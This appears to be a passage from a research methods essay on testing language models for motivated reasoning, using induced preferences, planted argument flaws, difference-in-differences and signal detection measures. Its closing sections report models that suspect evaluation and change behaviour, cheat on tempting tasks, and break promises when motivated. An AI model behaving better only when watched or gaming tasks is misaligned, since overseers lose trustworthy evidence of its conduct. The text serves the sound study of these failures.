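The method can also fail unnoticed. The researchers had to revise their documents and training many times to get reliable results, so if a new model shows no effect, flawed documents may be the cause. Training can also have side effects. Both copies of the earlier o3 version broke fewer promises than before reading the documents, perhaps because so much text about honesty had made it more salient. Comparing the two copies with each other avoids mistaking a shared side effect for a preference.

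### What to measure

The model should rate each argument in a fresh conversation and list the faults it finds. Counting those faults can be difficult. In *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, Favero, Frases and colleagues (2025) had models write critical questions about extracts from political debates. Under the task's published scoring scheme, a question is "useful" if it could challenge an argument in the text, "unhelpful" if it is valid but unlikely to do so, and "invalid" if it can't be used to challenge any argument there. A program scored new questions by matching them to ones already labelled, but on the final test it could not score 28% to 36% of them.

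Models weren't much help in picking useful questions either. When a model chose three questions from a list of eight, about 59% of its choices were useful, compared with 56% for random choices and 94% for the best possible ones. Planted faults make grading easier, because the grader only has to check whether the model named a particular fault. People should still check a sample of any other objections.

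A researcher could measure how much evidence a model requests by adapting the experiments in which people decided when to stop looking at evidence. The model can request up to ten further reports before it says whether a prediction is well supported. The reports on both sides have the same sample sizes and equally strong results, and arrive in the same order. Each request should carry a penalty, such as using up part of a limited budget, because otherwise the model may always request all ten.

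The researcher should also measure how far each argument moves the model's confidence in its verdict, in log odds. Asking for the model's confidence in separate conversations, with and without the argument, is better than asking twice in one conversation, because the model may keep its second number close to its first.

Comparing the model's ratings of the sound and flawed versions of an argument shows how heavily it penalizes the flaw. Suppose the model notices the missing evidence on both sides, but lowers its rating of the unwelcome argument by 1.5 points and of the welcome one by only 0.5. Counting the flaws it notices would not reveal this double standard.

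### Comparing each argument with itself

Once the researcher can switch the model's preference, each argument can serve as its own comparison. Suppose the model's average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, are:

| | Argument for allowing it | Argument for forbidding it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model prefers allowing it | 6.1 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Model prefers forbidding it | 5.5 | 4.9 | 0.6 |

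The argument for allowing assisted dying gets the higher rating in both rows. It may be the better argument, or the model's prior may favour it. The sign of motivated reasoning is that its lead grows when the model prefers its conclusion. A *difference-in-differences* measures that growth. If *R*(*x*, *y*) is the average rating of the argument for verdict *x* when the model prefers verdict *y*, then

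*D* = [*R*(allow, allow) − *R*(forbid, allow)] − [*R*(allow, forbid) − *R*(forbid, forbid)].

In this example, *D* is 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. Each argument is welcome in one row and unwelcome in the other, so arguments score on average 0.6 points higher when they are welcome, which is half of *D*.

Suppose a welcome argument gets a bonus of *w*, and the two arguments would be rated *q*₁ and *q*₂ without it. The difference between their ratings is *q*₁ + *w* − *q*₂ in the first row and *q*₁ − *q*₂ − *w* in the second. Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves 2*w*, which doesn't depend on the quality of either argument.

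A fixed prior also cancels, but only if switching the preference doesn't change the model's beliefs. The researcher should therefore ask the model, under each preference, how likely each prediction is. Assigning the model a role might change its answers because it takes on the beliefs of the group it is working for. But a statement about the company's business gives the model no information about dying patients, so if that statement changes the answers, the model has adjusted its beliefs to suit its preference.

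The calculation also cancels any preference the model already had. A model whose training left it with a strong lean towards allowing assisted dying might treat opposing arguments unfairly and still have a *D* of zero, because the company's interests don't affect its ratings. The masked ratings are better for detecting that kind of bias.

Adding a condition with no assigned preference would show whether an induced bias comes from leniency toward welcome arguments or harshness toward unwelcome ones. If the argument for allowing assisted dying gets 6.0 in that condition, the gap between its scores of 6.1 when welcome and 5.5 when unwelcome comes mostly from harshness. For yes-or-no judgments, the researcher should compare log odds, as Højmark and colleagues did. On that scale, the gap in broken promises was about 4.2 for the late version of o3 and 0.7 for the earlier one.

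### A lower bar or a better search

A model that finds more faults in unwelcome arguments may be reading them more carefully, or it may be quicker to call something a fault. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, can separate these explanations. One proposal is to use it in tests that plant faults in the arguments and assign the model a preference.

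Suppose there are 200 arguments on each side, 100 flawed and 100 sound, and the model says whether each is flawed. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of flawed arguments that it calls flawed. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the share of sound arguments that it calls flawed. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. *Sensitivity*, *d*′, measures how well the model tells flawed arguments from sound ones, with 0 meaning no better than chance. The *criterion*, *c*, is the model's threshold for calling an argument flawed. A negative value means that the model tends to call arguments flawed, and a positive value means that it tends to call them sound.

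Here are two ways in which a model could treat unwelcome arguments differently from welcome ones:

| | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome arguments | 70 | 16 | 1.52 | +0.24 |
| Unwelcome arguments, lower bar | 90 | 40 | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Unwelcome arguments, better detection | 90 | 16 | 2.28 | −0.14 |

Because the model is quicker to call unwelcome arguments faulty, it catches 20 more planted faults in them than in welcome arguments, but it also mistakenly calls 24 more sound arguments faulty. It is no better at telling faulty arguments from sound ones when they are unwelcome, since its sensitivity is about 1.5 for both groups. Overall accuracy would hide this double standard, because the model judges 150 of the 200 unwelcome arguments correctly and 154 of the welcome ones.

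With better detection, the model catches the extra faults without raising more false alarms, and its sensitivity rises to about 2.3. Searching harder for faults would produce this pattern, which resembles that of Dawson and colleagues' students, who tested a rule better when they disliked it. The model still applies unequal scrutiny, but its main failing is that it accepts 30 flawed arguments with welcome conclusions.

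The criterion also changes in this case, from +0.24 to −0.14, even though the model is no more likely to call a sound argument flawed. It changes because *c* is measured from the midpoint between typical sound and typical flawed arguments, and that midpoint shifts when flaws become easier to detect. Researchers should therefore report hits and false alarms as well as *c*.

A prior could justify a lower bar for calling an argument flawed. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a judge who expects a share *p* of arguments to be flawed should set *c* at −ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]/*d*′. The judge who was 90% sure of her verdict expected flaws in 85% of opposing arguments and 45% of supporting ones. If her sensitivity is 1.5, she should set *c* at about −1.16 for opposing arguments and +0.13 for supporting ones, which is an even larger gap than the one between −0.51 and +0.24.

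Researchers can remove this justification by telling the model that exactly half the arguments on each side contain a planted fault. The best criterion is then 0 for both sides. A model with a criterion of −0.51 for unwelcome arguments and +0.24 for welcome ones would find fault too readily with the unwelcome arguments and not readily enough with the welcome ones.

With 100 arguments of each kind per side, the gap of 0.75 in the criterion has a 95% margin of error of about 0.29, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The margin for the difference in sensitivity is about 0.57, so the test can't establish that the model searched both sides equally well. These margins assume 400 different arguments. Asking about the same ten arguments forty times each would measure precisely how the model treats those ten, but would be a poor guide to how it treats arguments in general.

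The formulas also assume that the model's impressions of sound and flawed arguments vary by the same amount. Researchers can check this by asking the model how sure it is of each judgment, then calculating *d*′ with stricter and looser cut-offs. If the assumption holds, *d*′ should stay about the same.

### Other explanations for unequal ratings

The model should judge each half of a pair in a separate conversation, because if it sees both, it may copy its first answer. The order of questions within a conversation can also matter, as it did in Sadhu and colleagues' test, so the tester should ask for a rating before a list of faults in half the conversations and for the list first in the other half.

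Length and style can also favour one side. Of the style features measured in Chen and colleagues' study of Reddit arguments, length best predicted whether models found a reply persuasive. Models were also more receptive to replies with links or lists and less receptive to those with words such as "we" and "our". They gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. Two arguments of equal length could therefore still differ in how persuasive a model finds them if one cites an expert and the other describes a suffering patient.

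Models have probably read many more objections to some arguments than to others. For example, the claim that families will pressure dying patients may have more familiar rebuttals than the claim that patients will not dare to wait, so a model could list more faults in the first just by remembering them. Switching the model's preference helps, since the model can recall the same rebuttals under both preferences. But this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model with a motive to attack an argument may make more use of a large stock of objections than of a small one. Researchers should therefore check separately how the model's scrutiny of each argument changes when its preference is switched, and include some questions about invented practices that no one has debated.

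A model may also favor arguments that match the user's opinion. The prompt in the main test should not reveal that opinion, though models sometimes infer the user's politics anyway. In a further test, researchers could vary the user's opinion and the company's interests separately to measure how much the slant changes with each.

If another model grades the answers, its biases can distort the results. For planted faults, researchers know which arguments are flawed, so the grader only has to decide whether an answer names the right fault. Researchers can hide the argument's conclusion and the tested model's preferred verdict from the grader. They can also give the grader the same test. If the grader's criterion differs between the two sides, they should replace the grader, or at least have people on both sides of the issue check its work.

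### When the model suspects a test

A model that suspects researchers are checking for double standards might apply a single standard only during the test. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

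A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved its performance in opposite directions.

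A newer model did react to a more general remark. In a quick and tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark that "measures agent behaviour". Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line may have reduced cheating partly because it hinted at what the test was measuring.

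The most useful control is to vary the apparent purpose of the task. Some prompts could present it as checking arguments for clarity, others as checking facts, and others as a test of even-handedness. If the double standard shrinks only when the prompt mentions even-handedness, the model can apply a single standard but doesn't by default. This matters because users rarely tell a chatbot that they are checking it for bias.

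Researchers should report how much the results change between these prompts as well as how often the model mentions a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes a similar point about Anthropic's audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice. But Anthropic published little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

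A reasoning trace that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model didn't suspect one. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's article, found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

Making the test realistic also helps. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, had models work as research assistants in a simulated AI lab, and the models could not reliably tell records of these sessions from records of real use. A test of moral arguments could look like ordinary editing work. The user might paste in a letter to a newspaper about assisted dying, along with letters on other subjects, and ask which have weaknesses to fix before publication. The researcher would plant the same faults as before and could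 still count hits and false alarms.
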